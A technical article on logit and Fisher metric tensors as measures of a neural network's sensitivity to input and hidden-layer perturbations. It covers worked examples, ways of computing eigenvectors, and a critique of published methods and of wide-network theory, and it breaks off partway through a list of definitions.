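# Metric tensors on inputs and hidden neurons as measures of a neural network's sensitivity to perturbation

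## How a metric tensor measures sensitivity

A metric tensor on a neural network's input is a symmetric matrix that assigns a squared length to every small change in the input, where the length is the size of the resulting change in the output. Researchers build it from the network's derivatives at a given input. Its eigenvalues rank the directions of change from those that move the output most to those that do not move it at all. The same construction applies to changes in the activity of hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The matrix identifies the most sensitive directions, so it should have some connection to where such changes succeed.

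### From inputs to probabilities

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes C scores from it, one for each class. These scores are the logits, written z. A last step, the softmax, turns them into class probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels in the softmax fraction. This explains most of the difference between the two metrics below.

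A perturbation dx is a small change to x. To first order, it changes the logits by J dx, where J is the Jacobian, the C × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ. Row i is the gradient of logit i, which points in the direction in input space along which that logit rises fastest.

A simple example is a classifier with two inputs and two classes, whose logits are z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂, so J has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Because this network is linear, J is the same at every input and J dx is the exact change in the logits. In a real network, J varies from input to input, so anything computed from it holds only near the input where J was computed. The logits differ by 2x₁, so the network picks class 1 when x₁ is positive and class 2 when it is negative, whatever the value of x₂.

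For the input (0.05, 3), the network assigns class 1 a probability of about 0.525. Subtracting 0.1 from the first number changes the prediction to class 2, so the perturbed input is a simple adversarial example. Changing only the second number, by any amount, would leave the prediction at class 1.

Two papers pose the attacker's problem differently. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, fix the length of the perturbation and look for the one that changes the output most. A metric tensor can be used to solve the second problem. Whether it also helps with the first has to be tested by experiment, because a large change in the output doesn't always change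 the predicted class.

### The logit metric

The squared size of the change in the logits follows directly from the first-order expansion:

‖z(x + dx) − z(x)‖² ≈ ‖J dx‖² = (J dx)ᵀ(J dx) = dxᵀJᵀJ dx

The n × n matrix JᵀJ is the logit metric. It is symmetric, and dxᵀJᵀJ dx is never negative because it is a squared length.

In the example, JᵀJ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). A step of (0.1, 0) moves the logits by (0.2, 0), a squared change of 0.04, which is the top-left entry times 0.1². A step of (0, 0.1) moves both logits by 0.1, a squared change of 0.02. Taking both steps at once gives a squared change of 0.10, which is the sum of the two plus 0.04 from the off-diagonal entries. If the steps have opposite signs, (0.1, −0.1), those entries subtract 0.04 and the squared change is 0.02. The network's response to several inputs changing together therefore depends on the off-diagonal entries as well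 as on its sensitivity to each input alone.

The eigenvectors of JᵀJ show which perturbations change the output most. An eigenvector v is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, so JᵀJv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If v has length one, then vᵀJᵀJv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the squared output change per unit of squared perturbation length in that direction. Because JᵀJ is symmetric, it has a full set of unit eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any perturbation is a combination of them with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. The squared output change is then λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …, and the squared length of the perturbation is a₁² + a₂² + …. A perturbation of fixed length therefore changes the output most when it lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Tron and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to reach the same conclusion for the Fisher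 metric, defined below. They show that on a sphere of radius ε the quadratic form can peak only at an eigenvector, where its value is λε².

Here the eigenvalues are 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, or about 5.24 and 0.76. The top eigenvector is roughly (0.85, 0.53), and the other is perpendicular to it. A step of length 0.1 changes the logits by 0.23 along the top eigenvector and by 0.09 along the other. The ratio of those changes is 2.6. The ratio of the eigenvalues is 6.9 because eigenvalues measure squared change, so using it without taking the square root overstates how much the network's sensitivity differs between the two directions.

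The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary. Both v and −v give the same squared change, so the metric does not determine which of them lowers the probability of the correct class, and an attacker has to try both.

### The Fisher metric

A step of (0, 0.1) in the example has a positive length under the logit metric, yet it changes no probability. Anyone who cares about the predicted probabilities needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

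KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Let p be the prediction at x and q the prediction at x + dx. The divergence between p and q is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when dx = 0. Its first derivative there is therefore zero, as Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) point out in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, and the first nonzero term in its expansion is quadratic.

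Working in logits gives that term in a few lines. The log-probability of class i is zᵢ − L(z), where L(z) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ). If the logits change by dz, substituting this into the definition gives

KL = L(z + dz) − L(z) − Σᵢ pᵢ dzᵢ

The derivative of L with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, so the linear terms cancel. The second derivatives of L form the matrix with entries pᵢ − pᵢ² on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ. That leaves KL ≈ ½ dzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)dz, and putting J dx in place of dz gives

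KL(p(x)‖p(x + dx)) ≈ ½ dxᵀG dx, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

G is the Fisher metric. The network's curvature, meaning the second-order part of dz, does not appear in G because the divergence has no linear term in dz. That part therefore contributes to the divergence only at third order. Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence but not this quadratic term.

The夸dratic form dzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)dz expands to Σ pᵢ dzᵢ² − (Σ pᵢ dzᵢ)², which is the variance of the logit changes when class i has weight pᵢ. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole Fisher metric in the same way, as the variance of the logit gradients under the predicted probabilities. The variance is zero if every logit rises by the same amount. It is small if one class has nearly all the probability, unless the logits change a great deal.

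In the example, any input with x₁ = 0 gives p = (0.5, 0.5). A perturbation (a, b) changes the logits by 2a + b and b. These changes have mean a + b, and each differs from the mean by |a|, so their variance is a² and G = diag(1, 0). The first input has eigenvalue 1, and the second has eigenvalue 0 because changing x₂ moves both logits equally. The top eigenvector is (1, 0), about 32 degrees from the top eigenvector of the logit metric, so the direction of greatest sensitivity depends on the metric even in a network this simple.

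The table compares the two metrics, and the quadratic formula with the exact divergence (in natural logarithms), for several steps from such an input.

| Perturbation | Change in logits | Squared logit change | Exact KL | ½ dxᵀG dx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.00499 | 0.005 |
| (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 | 0.00499 | 0.005 |
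| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.434 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | 36 | 2.31 | 4.5 |

The formula is accurate to within 0.2% for a step of 0.1, but gives nearly twice the true value for a step of 3. The steps in the second and third rows have the same length under the logit metric, but only the third changes the prediction.

The Fisher metric also depends on the prediction. In the example, it equals diag(4p₁p₂, 0) at every input. The first entry is 1 at even odds and about 0.04 when the network is 99 percent sure, even though J is the same in both cases. The example is a logistic regression on x₁, and Miyato and colleagues derive the same factor, p(1 − p), for logistic regression in general.

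Researchers use different formulas and names for G. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use a sum over classes, Σᵢ pᵢ(∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ, where the gradients are with respect to the input. This sum equals G because ∇log pᵢ is the gradient of logit i minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, call G the data information matrix to distinguish it from the older Fisher matrix, which has the same formula but takes derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Many authors call either matrix the "Fisher information matrix."

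The logit metric, JᵀJ, is also a Fisher matrix if the network's outputs are treated as average responses with Gaussian noise of equal size on each. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) uses this model to predict which distortions of an image people notice most and least, taking the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues as the predictions. Choosing between the two metrics therefore means choosing whether to model the output as noisy real numbers or as a draw from C classes.

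### Pullback, rank and degeneracy

Both metrics are built the same way. A matrix H defines the squared length of a small output change dz as dzᵀH dz, and each input perturbation is assigned the length of the output change it causes. The resulting metric on the input space is JᵀHJ, called the pullback of H because it applies the output space's measure of length to the input space. H is the identity matrix for the logit metric and diag(p) − ppᵀ for the Fisher metric. Zhao and colleagues use the probabilities as outputs instead of the logits, which changes both the Jacobian and H but gives the same Fisher metric G.

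The same method works for perturbations to hidden layers. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, apply it to the features inside an image model, with J as the Jacobian of everything downstream. They also point out that a procedure written for JᵀJ works with any positive-definite H, because the pullback is then the ordinary JᵀJ of a network with one more linear layer at the end.

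The number of classes, C, limits the rank of such a matrix, which is its number of nonzero eigenvalues. J has C rows, so J dx can vary in at most C independent ways, and JᵀJ has at most C nonzero eigenvalues however many inputs there are. The Fisher metric has at most C − 1, because an equal shift of all the logits has zero length under diag(p) − ppᵀ. Tron and colleagues prove the same bound by noting that the probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and at most C − 1 of them can be independent. In the two-class example, the logit metric has rank 2 and the Fisher metric has rank 1.

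The limit is severe with real data. Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and fall into ten classes. The Fisher metric of any network that classifies them has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues at each image, so at least 775 independent directions have length zero. A layer narrower than the output tightens the limit further, as in language models, where the "classes" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2-small has 50,257 possible tokens but computes all their logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Geometry* that this hidden state limits the metric's rank. Each token of a prompt also enters the model as 768 numbers, so a prompt of two or more tokens has at least 1,536 input dimensions, and some directions must have length zero.

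In geometry, a metric tensor gives every nonzero vector a positive length. A pullback does so only if no nonzero perturbation satisfies J dx = 0, and a network with more inputs than classes always has such perturbations. The logit and Fisher metrics are therefore degenerate (some authors say "singular"). They are symmetric and never give a negative squared length, but they give zero length to every vector in a subspace called the kernel. A perturbation in the kernel leaves the output unchanged to first order at that input. A longer step in the same direction may still change the output because J varies with the input, and Cavanagh and colleagues warn that a direction in the kernel at one point may not be in the kernel at another. In the two-class example, the second input can change by any amount without affecting the output only because that network is linear.

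### Where the idea came from

Jeffreys and Rao first used Fisher information as a metric in the 1940s. Shun-ichi Amari later developed it into information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces. In that work, the perturbed quantities were the parameters of a statistical model. Miyato and colleagues instead expanded the divergence in a network's input, to train smoother classifiers. Nayebi and Ganguli pulled the Fisher metric back to the input to study why networks with saturated neurons resist attack. Zhao and colleagues used its top eigenvector as an attack and its eigenvalues to detect attacks. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, averaged the logit metric over many inputs, extended it to hidden neurons and worked out what its eigenvalues look like in very wide random networks.

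## Choosing and computing the metric

Computing a metric tensor requires deciding whether to measure output changes in logits or probabilities, whether to use one input or average over many, and how to measure the size of a perturbation. Each choice can change the top eigenvalue by a factor of ten or more, so a reported eigenvalue means little unless these choices are reported with it.

### Logits or probabilities

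The Fisher metric suits questions about the predicted probabilities because it depends only on them. As Zhao and colleagues point out, two networks that compute the same probabilities in different ways have the same Fisher metric. Their logit metrics can differ greatly, for instance if one network adds 100x₁ to every logit.

The drawback of the Fisher metric is that it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Its top eigenvalue is at most the top eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ times that of the logit metric, JᵀJ. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) shows that the first factor lies between the second-largest probability and twice the largest value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For two classes with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, this factor is 0.0198, so the top Fisher eigenvalue is at most 2 percent of the top logit eigenvalue, however sensitive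 the logits are. The logit metric is therefore safer, or at least worth computing as well, when comparing inputs on which the network's confidence differs.

Zhang and colleagues state this bound with two different factors. The main text uses the largest pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is too small, while the appendix proves the bound with twice that. For example, with two equally likely classes and logits x₁ and −x₁, the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 2 and that of G is 1, but the main-text bound would limit the top eigenvalue of G to 0.5.

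A compromise is to subtract the average logit from every logit before differentiating. This removes any shift common to all the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities, without weighting the metric by the network's confidence. In the two-class example from the previous section, the centred logits are x₁ and −x₁, and their metric is diag(2, 0). Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the same as for the Fisher metric. However, doubling all the logits still quadruples every eigenvalue without changing any predicted class.

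The "empirical Fisher" uses only the gradient for the true label, which training code computes anyway, instead of the Fisher metric's average over classes. This shortcut is best avoided because it can get the metric's scale badly wrong. With two classes, let g be the difference between the two logit gradients. The Fisher metric is then p₁p₂ggᵀ, while the shortcut gives (1 − p_y)²ggᵀ, where p_y is the probability of the true label. The shortcut is therefore 99 times too small when the network is 99 percent sure and right, and 99 times too large when it is 99 percent sure and wrong. Sun measured the error in the analogous matrix over a network's weights. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the average error in the diagonal entries was 54 times the true value.

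### One input or an average

Suppose a network with a single output has gradient (1, 0) at one input and (0, 1) at another. The metric at each input has top eigenvalue 1, but the average of the two metrics is diag(0.5, 0.5), whose top eigenvalue is 0.5. With N inputs that have mutually orthogonal gradients of length one, the average has top eigenvalue 1/N, although the network is just as sensitive at each input as before.

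The drop occurs because the two quantities measure sensitivity to different kinds of perturbation. Karakida and colleagues define their averaged metric A as the mean squared output change when the same perturbation is applied to every input. That suits a camera with a constant fault, or a hidden neuron whose activity is always slightly too high. If an attacker tailors the perturbation to each image, one instead needs the metric at each input, and can then average the top eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue of the averaged metric never exceeds this average, and equals it only if a single direction is a top eigenvector at every input.

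Some attackers want one perturbation for all inputs, called a universal adversarial perturbation. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the top eigenvector of an averaged gradient matrix as the direction for such an attack. It also gives a small example in which a principal component of the data, a direction along which the inputs vary, has no effect on the function. How much the inputs vary in a direction therefore doesn't show how sensitive the network is to it.

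A related method divides each gradient by its length before averaging. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a proof of why the top eigenvectors of the resulting matrix contain successful universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and later Khrulkov and Oseledets, had already observed this in experiments. Dividing by length can change which direction is the top eigenvector. If one input in ten has gradient (10, 0) and the other nine have (0, 1), the plain average is diag(10, 0.9), and its top eigenvector is the direction that affects only the one input. After the division, the average is diag(0.1, 0.9), and its top eigenvector is the direction that affects the other nine.

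Averaging also loses the signs of the gradients. Gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at two inputs give the same averaged metric as two gradients of (1, 0), but in the first case a fixed step along the first axis raises the output for one input and lowers it for the other. The matrix in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* uses only inputs that the classifier assigns to one class, so a single step is more likely to change the output in the same direction for all of them.

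Even when each input has its own metric, the eigenvalues can vary so widely across a dataset that quantiles summarize them better than means. Zhang and colleagues report both the mean top eigenvalue and the mean of its reciprocal. For VGG16, an image classifier, the mean eigenvalue was 0.09, whose reciprocal is about 11, but the mean reciprocal was 97,686. A few inputs with eigenvalues near zero must have produced almost all of that mean reciprocal. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median eigenvalue of 0.14 for an adversarially trained classifier, with a third of the images below 0.01.

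### The size of a perturbation

The top eigenvector gives the direction of the most damaging step only if the step's size is measured by Euclidean length, which depends on the units of the input. For pixels that run from 0 to 255, every eigenvalue is 65,025 (255²) times smaller than for the same pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues also depend on resolution. If an image is enlarged sevenfold in each direction by copying pixels, and the network averages each block back to one pixel, the top eigenvalue falls by a factor of 49 even though the network computes the same result. Eigenvalues from networks with different input sizes or scalings are therefore not comparable until they are converted to common units.

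Many studies of adversarial examples instead use the max-norm, which limits how much each pixel can change to some ε, but not how many pixels change. This can reverse the ranking of directions. Suppose one eigenvector lies entirely on a single pixel and has eigenvalue 4, while another is spread evenly over 100 other pixels and has eigenvalue 1. For steps of equal Euclidean length, the first produces four times the squared output change of the second. Under the max-norm, the first produces a squared change of at most 4ε², while the second can produce 100ε², because changing 100 pixels by ε each gives a step of squared length 100ε².

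When the max-norm of the perturbation δ is limited to ε, Wei and colleagues take the sign of each entry of the top eigenvector and multiply it by ε. This is exact if the metric G has only one nonzero eigenvalue, as the Fisher metric does with two classes. With more classes it is a heuristic, because the best perturbation is at one of the 2ⁿ corners of a cube and the eigenvector's signs may not give the best one. Repeating the update δ ← ε sign(Gδ) takes little computation and can improve the result. It never reduces δᵀGδ, though it can stop at a corner that isn't the best.

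### The Fisher matrix of the weights

Most software for computing a network's Fisher matrix computes the one for its weights, which can be unrelated to the one for its inputs. For example, suppose a classifier has one weight θ and one input x, and gives class 1 the logit θx and class 2 the logit 0. If p is the predicted probability of class 1, the Fisher information is p(1 − p)x² for the weight and p(1 − p)θ² for the input. With θ = 0.1 and x = 3, these are 2.2 and 0.0024, so by this measure the prediction is 900 times as sensitive to the weight as to the input.

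Karakida and colleagues analyse both kinds of matrix in one framework, writing F for the weights and A for the inputs and hidden neurons, so results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. F is naturally defined as an average over the data because all inputs share the same weights, but averaging is optional for input perturbations.

Input gradients also take less computation than weight gradients. To get exact values for the weights, Sun needed a separate backward pass (one sweep of derivatives from output to input) for every class on each of 8,192 examples. Each input gradient belongs to its own example, so one backward pass from the sum of a logit over a batch returns the correct gradient for every image in it, provided the network processes the images independently. With batches of 64, covering all 8,192 examples takes 128 passes per class. Approximations designed for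 the weights may not work for inputs. Keeping only the diagonal is common for weights, but on inputs it discards the off-diagonal entries that determine how pixels act together.

### The small matrix

The metric for a 224 × 224 pixel colour image is a matrix with 150,528 rows and columns, which takes about 91 gigabytes to store at four bytes per entry. Storing it is unnecessary because a matrix with one row and column per class has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The procedure for the Fisher metric at one input is as follows.

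1. Run the network forward to get the probabilities p, then run one backward pass per class to get qₖ, the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input.
2. Multiply each qₖ by √pₖ and make the results the columns of an n × C matrix R, so that G = RRᵀ.
3. Compute the C × C matrix P = RᵀR, whose entry in row i and column j is √(pᵢpⱼ) qᵢᵀqⱼ.
4. Find the top eigenvalue μ of P and its unit eigenvector u.
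5. The top eigenvalue of G is μ, and its top eigenvector is Ru/√μ.

This works because multiplying both sides of Pu = μu by R gives RRᵀRu = μRu, and RRᵀ = G. So Ru is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue, and its squared length is uᵀPu = μ. The same steps give the other nonzero eigenvalues. For the logit metric, R is Jᵀ and the small matrix is JJᵀ.

In the two-class example with even odds, the logit gradients are (2, 1) and (0, 1) and their average is (1, 1), so q₁ = (1, 0) and q₂ = (−1, 0). The matrix P has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and Ru is (1, 0), as expected.

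According to Zhang and colleagues, this approach takes about C²n + C³ operations once the gradients are available, compared with Cn² + n³ for building and decomposing the full matrix. With 1,000 classes and the image size above, the gradients take up 0.6 gigabytes and P takes up four megabytes. The approach is exact, and there is little reason to use anything else for a few hundred classes or fewer.

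The small matrix can also be used for an averaged metric. R then has one column for every class of every input, with each column divided by √N, and the small matrix is CN × CN. Karakida and colleagues use this form, which they call the dual, to derive their theory. In practice, it soon becomes large. For 1,000 images and ten classes it has 10,000 rows, whereas the full metric for CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 colour images has 3,072. Once CN exceeds n, it is better to build the n × n matrix by adding up the inputs' contributions, or to use an iterative method.

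### Power iteration and Lanczos

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector by multiplying a vector by G again and again. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the top eigenvector more than any other part, so that direction gradually takes over. Zhao and colleagues carry out the multiplication with the class gradients and never form G:

1. Start with a random unit vector b.
2. For each class, compute the inner product cₖ = qₖᵀb.
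3. Replace b by Σ pₖcₖqₖ, and divide it by its length.
4. Repeat until the eigenvalue estimate, Σ pₖcₖ², stops changing.
5. Check the loss at x + εb, and switch to −b if the loss has fallen.

The last step chooses the sign, which the metric does not determine. Each round takes about 2Cn multiplications. The number of rounds depends on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues, because the unwanted part of b shrinks by a factor λ₂/λ₁ each round. If the second eigenvalue is half the first, seven rounds shrink that part about a hundredfold. If the ratio is 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 rounds. Stopping early can only underestimate the top eigenvalue, since no direction gives a larger value. The estimated eigenvalue usually converges well before the eigenvector does, so finding the direction requires a stricter tolerance.

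The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps the whole sequence b, Gb, G²b and so on, and approximates the eigenvectors with the best linear combinations of these vectors. It therefore needs fewer products and returns several leading eigenvalues at once. For the Fisher metric of a ten-class network, it finishes within ten products in exact arithmetic, because the matrix has at most ten distinct eigenvalues (zero and up to nine nonzero values).

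With very many classes, even one backward pass per class takes too much compute. Modern automatic differentiation software can instead compute Jb, the rate at which all the logits change along b, in a single forward sweep. Multiplying the resulting vector a by diag(p) − ppᵀ takes little compute, since Sun multiplies each entry of a by its probability and then subtracts (pᵀa)p. One backward pass then multiplies that by Jᵀ. Computing Gb therefore takes two sweeps through the network regardless of C. For GPT-2-small, with its 50,257 possible tokens, thirty rounds of power iteration take 60 sweeps instead of 50,257 backward passes.

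A lower bound on the top eigenvalue of G takes a single backward pass. The bound is κ‖Jᵀw‖², where w is the top eigenvector of diag(p) − ppᵀ and κ is its eigenvalue. Sun proves that keeping only this eigenvector never overestimates the metric on the weights, and the argument holds for any Jacobian, including the one for inputs. The bound is exact with two classes but can be very loose when the network is undecided between many, because then no single eigenvector accounts for much of diag(p) − ppᵀ. In Sun's experiments on weights, estimates that used only the top eigenvector had an average error of 11 percent for a trained three-class model and 97 percent for a 100-class model with an untrained last layer.

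### Sampling the classes

Zhao and colleagues reduce the computation in another way for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They draw a class at random about 200 times, according to the predicted probabilities, and average over the draws. The sampled matrix equals the exact one on average, and they observed no loss in the effectiveness of the resulting attacks.

However, sampling can greatly underestimate sensitivity when the network is confident. Suppose, as before, that two classes have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, and let g be the difference between their logit gradients. The likely class contributes 0.000099 ggᵀ to the Fisher metric and the unlikely class contributes 0.0098 ggᵀ, so 99 percent of the metric comes from a class that has a 1 percent chance of being drawn. Ten draws miss that class about 90 percent of the time, and the estimate is then 99 times too small. Its direction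 is still correct, which may be part of the reason that sampling did not harm the attacks. The two-sweep product is a better choice for eigenvalues.

Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons for their disappointing results on a dataset with 200 classes. The large number of classes may have made their estimate of the Fisher matrix noisier and its top eigenvector less accurate, or the networks may not have learned the dataset well enough. The second explanation is more plausible, because their published algorithm sums over all the classes and so has no sampling noise at a given input.

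### Running times

The timings that Zhao and colleagues published are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much time each step saves. On CIFAR-10, a full decomposition took 1.49 seconds, Lanczos 0.30 and power iteration 0.28. On ImageNet, a full decomposition was infeasible. Power iteration took 47.8 seconds, and sampling cut that to 3.15. Sampling was fifteen times faster, although using a fifth as many draws as classes would suggest only a fivefold gain, possibly because many draws land on the same few likely classes, which need only one gradient each.

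Zhang and colleagues timed three methods on random matrices with 100,000 input dimensions. They ran power iteration for up to 1,000 rounds. The third method took the largest value of uᵀGu over 1,000 random directions u.

| Classes | Decomposing the small matrix | Power iteration | Maximum over random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0016 s | 0.0136 s | 0.2988 s |
| 100 | 0.0070 s | 0.0233 s | 0.0265 s |
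| 1,000 | 0.2649 s | 0.1964 s | 0.1378 s |
| 10,000 | 30.3 s | 1.35 s | 1.28 s |

The small matrix is fastest up to at least 100 classes. The times exclude computing the gradients, which on a real network can easily take longer than everything in the table. The methods also differ in accuracy, which makes the last column less useful than its times suggest. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues with 1,000 classes, the random maximum missed the true eigenvalue by 74 percent, even in its more favourable form, which uses random vectors with one entry per class.

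On real networks, computing the metric took longer than running an attack. Zhang and colleagues timed both on 500 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They don't give the unit of time, so only the ratios are informative. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the metric took 267 units, against 83 for projected gradient descent, an attack that increases the loss in 20 small steps. For a vision transformer, the figures were 310 and 234. Saving time is therefore a poor reason to choose the metric over an attack, at least with this implementation.

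### Estimating the metric from outputs alone

Sometimes only the network's outputs are available, as with a commercial service that returns class probabilities. Zhang and colleagues then replace derivatives by finite differences. For a unit direction u and a small step h, such as 0.001, they use

uᵀ∇log pₖ ≈ (log pₖ(x + hu) − log pₖ(x − hu)) / 2h

Two queries a small step apart in direction u are enough to estimate the derivative of log pₖ in that direction for every class k. Squaring these derivatives and averaging them with weights pₖ gives uᵀGu, the squared sensitivity in direction u. The estimate requires the service to report its probabilities precisely. If the gradient of log pₖ has length one and the input has 3,072 dimensions, a step of 0.001 in a random direction typically changes log pₖ by about 0.00002. A service that rounds probabilities to four decimals will usually return the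 same answer to both queries.

Finding the right direction is harder. Zhang and colleagues try many random directions and keep the largest value, which badly underestimates the top eigenvalue. If the metric has a single nonzero eigenvalue, G = λvvᵀ, then a unit vector u gives uᵀGu = λ(uᵀv)². In any orthonormal basis that includes v, the d squared entries of a random unit vector add up to one and are equal on average. So (uᵀv)² averages 1/d, and a random direction captures on average 1/d of the eigenvalue, or about 0.03 percent for a CIFAR image.

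Taking the maximum helps very little. The best of 1,000 random directions captures around 12/d of the top eigenvalue, or 0.4 percent for a CIFAR image. To capture half, a direction would have to lie within 45 degrees of v or −v, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ in 3,072 dimensions. The maximum does converge to the top eigenvalue as the number of directions grows, as Zhang and colleagues prove, but in high dimensions the number required is impractically large, not the moderate increase they say is enough. In their own test, with 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 directions, the maximum missed between 97 and 99.8 percent of the eigenvalue.

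The same gap appears on real images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report an average top eigenvalue of 0.73 with gradients and 0.0032 without, a factor of about 230. On a set of medical images, they report 5.95 and 0.0056, a factor of more than 1,000. Because the factor varies so much between datasets, no fixed correction would fix the estimate. They find it reassuring that both versions rank the two datasets in the same order, but with only two datasets that would happen half the time by chance. The 0.73 may also be too low, since their remarks on running time suggest that they used the random maximum there too, on the small matrix.

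Zhang and colleagues call this maximum the Hutchinson algorithm, but Hutchinson's 1989 method estimates the trace of G, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. The method uses vectors s whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. The product of two different entries averages zero and the square of each entry is one, so sᵀGs averages to the trace. Hutchinson's method takes the mean over many such vectors, whereas Zhang and colleagues take a maximum.

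Random sign vectors give a less noisy estimate of the trace than Gaussian vectors do, as Sun notes, but they are a bad choice for estimating the largest eigenvalue. On a small matrix with ten classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the error with Gaussian vectors fell from 32 to 10 percent as they went from 10 to 10,000 draws, while the error with random signs stayed between 54 and 62 percent. The likely reason is that only 1,024 sign vectors of length ten exist, so more draws can't help if none of them lies close to the top eigenvector.

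The trace is the more useful quantity to estimate when gradients are unavailable. With C classes, the Fisher metric has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so its top eigenvalue lies between trace/(C − 1) and the trace. With two classes the trace equals the top eigenvalue, and with ten it is at most nine times the top eigenvalue. The relative error of the estimate after m directions is at worst about √(2/m) in any dimension, so 200 directions, or 400 queries, reduce it to about 10 percent. When gradients are available, Sun's version needs only one backward pass per estimate. It multiplies each log pₖ by √pₖ and a random sign, adds the results, and takes the squared length of the sum's gradient, holding the factors √pₖ constant. Sun applies it to weights, but it works equally well for inputs.

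If the input is small enough, random directions are unnecessary. Stepping along each of the n pixel values in turn gives every class gradient after 2n queries, and the small matrix then yields the top eigenvalue and eigenvector, up to finite-difference error. This takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR image and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

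## The spectrum to expect in a wide network with random weights

Karakida and colleagues provide a baseline for judging the spectrum of the averaged metric A, using an untrained network with random weights and very wide hidden layers. Almost all of the eigenvalues are of order 1/M when the hidden layers have about M neurons, but the largest stays at order 1 however wide the network is. A few eigenvalues hundreds of times larger than the average are therefore normal, and finding them in a trained network is not by itself evidence that training made it fragile.

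The method comes from earlier work on the Fisher matrix of the weights, which is closely related to the neural tangent kernel that describes how very wide networks learn. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a few averages per layer determine that matrix's main eigenvalue statistics. The same averages can be used for the metrics on inputs and hidden neurons, where the algebra is simpler.

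### The model

The network is fully connected, so every neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the layer before. It has L layers of weights. Neuron i of layer l computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function φ:

uᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ + bᵢ, hᵢ = φ(uᵢ)

The hⱼ are the activities of the previous layer, and layer 0 is the input. The last layer has C outputs and no activation function, so its sums are the logits. Two common choices for φ are tanh and the ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise.

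Karakida and colleagues assume the following:

- Each weight is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ_w² divided by the number of neurons in the previous layer. Each bias is Gaussian with variance σ_b². Under this scaling the sums uᵢ stay the same size at any width, and practitioners initialise networks in a similar way.
- The metric averages over N inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Two such inputs are nearly at right angles.
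- The input and the hidden layers all grow in proportion to M, while L and C stay fixed.
- The network is "non-centred": either it has biases, or φ has a nonzero average over a standard Gaussian variable. ReLU networks qualify with or without biases, and tanh networks only with them.

### The order parameters

In a very wide layer, averages over neurons hardly depend on which random weights the network happens to have. Four such averages, the order parameters, are enough. Let a and b be two different inputs, and let δᵢ be the derivative of one chosen output f with respect to uᵢ. For layer l, with M_l neurons, define

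- s₁(l) = (1/M_l) Σᵢ hᵢ(a)², the average squared activity,
- s₂(l) = (1/M_l) Σᵢ hᵢ(a)hᵢ(b), the overlap between the activities that the two inputs produce,
- d₁(l) = Σᵢ δᵢ(a)², the squared length of the gradient at layer l,
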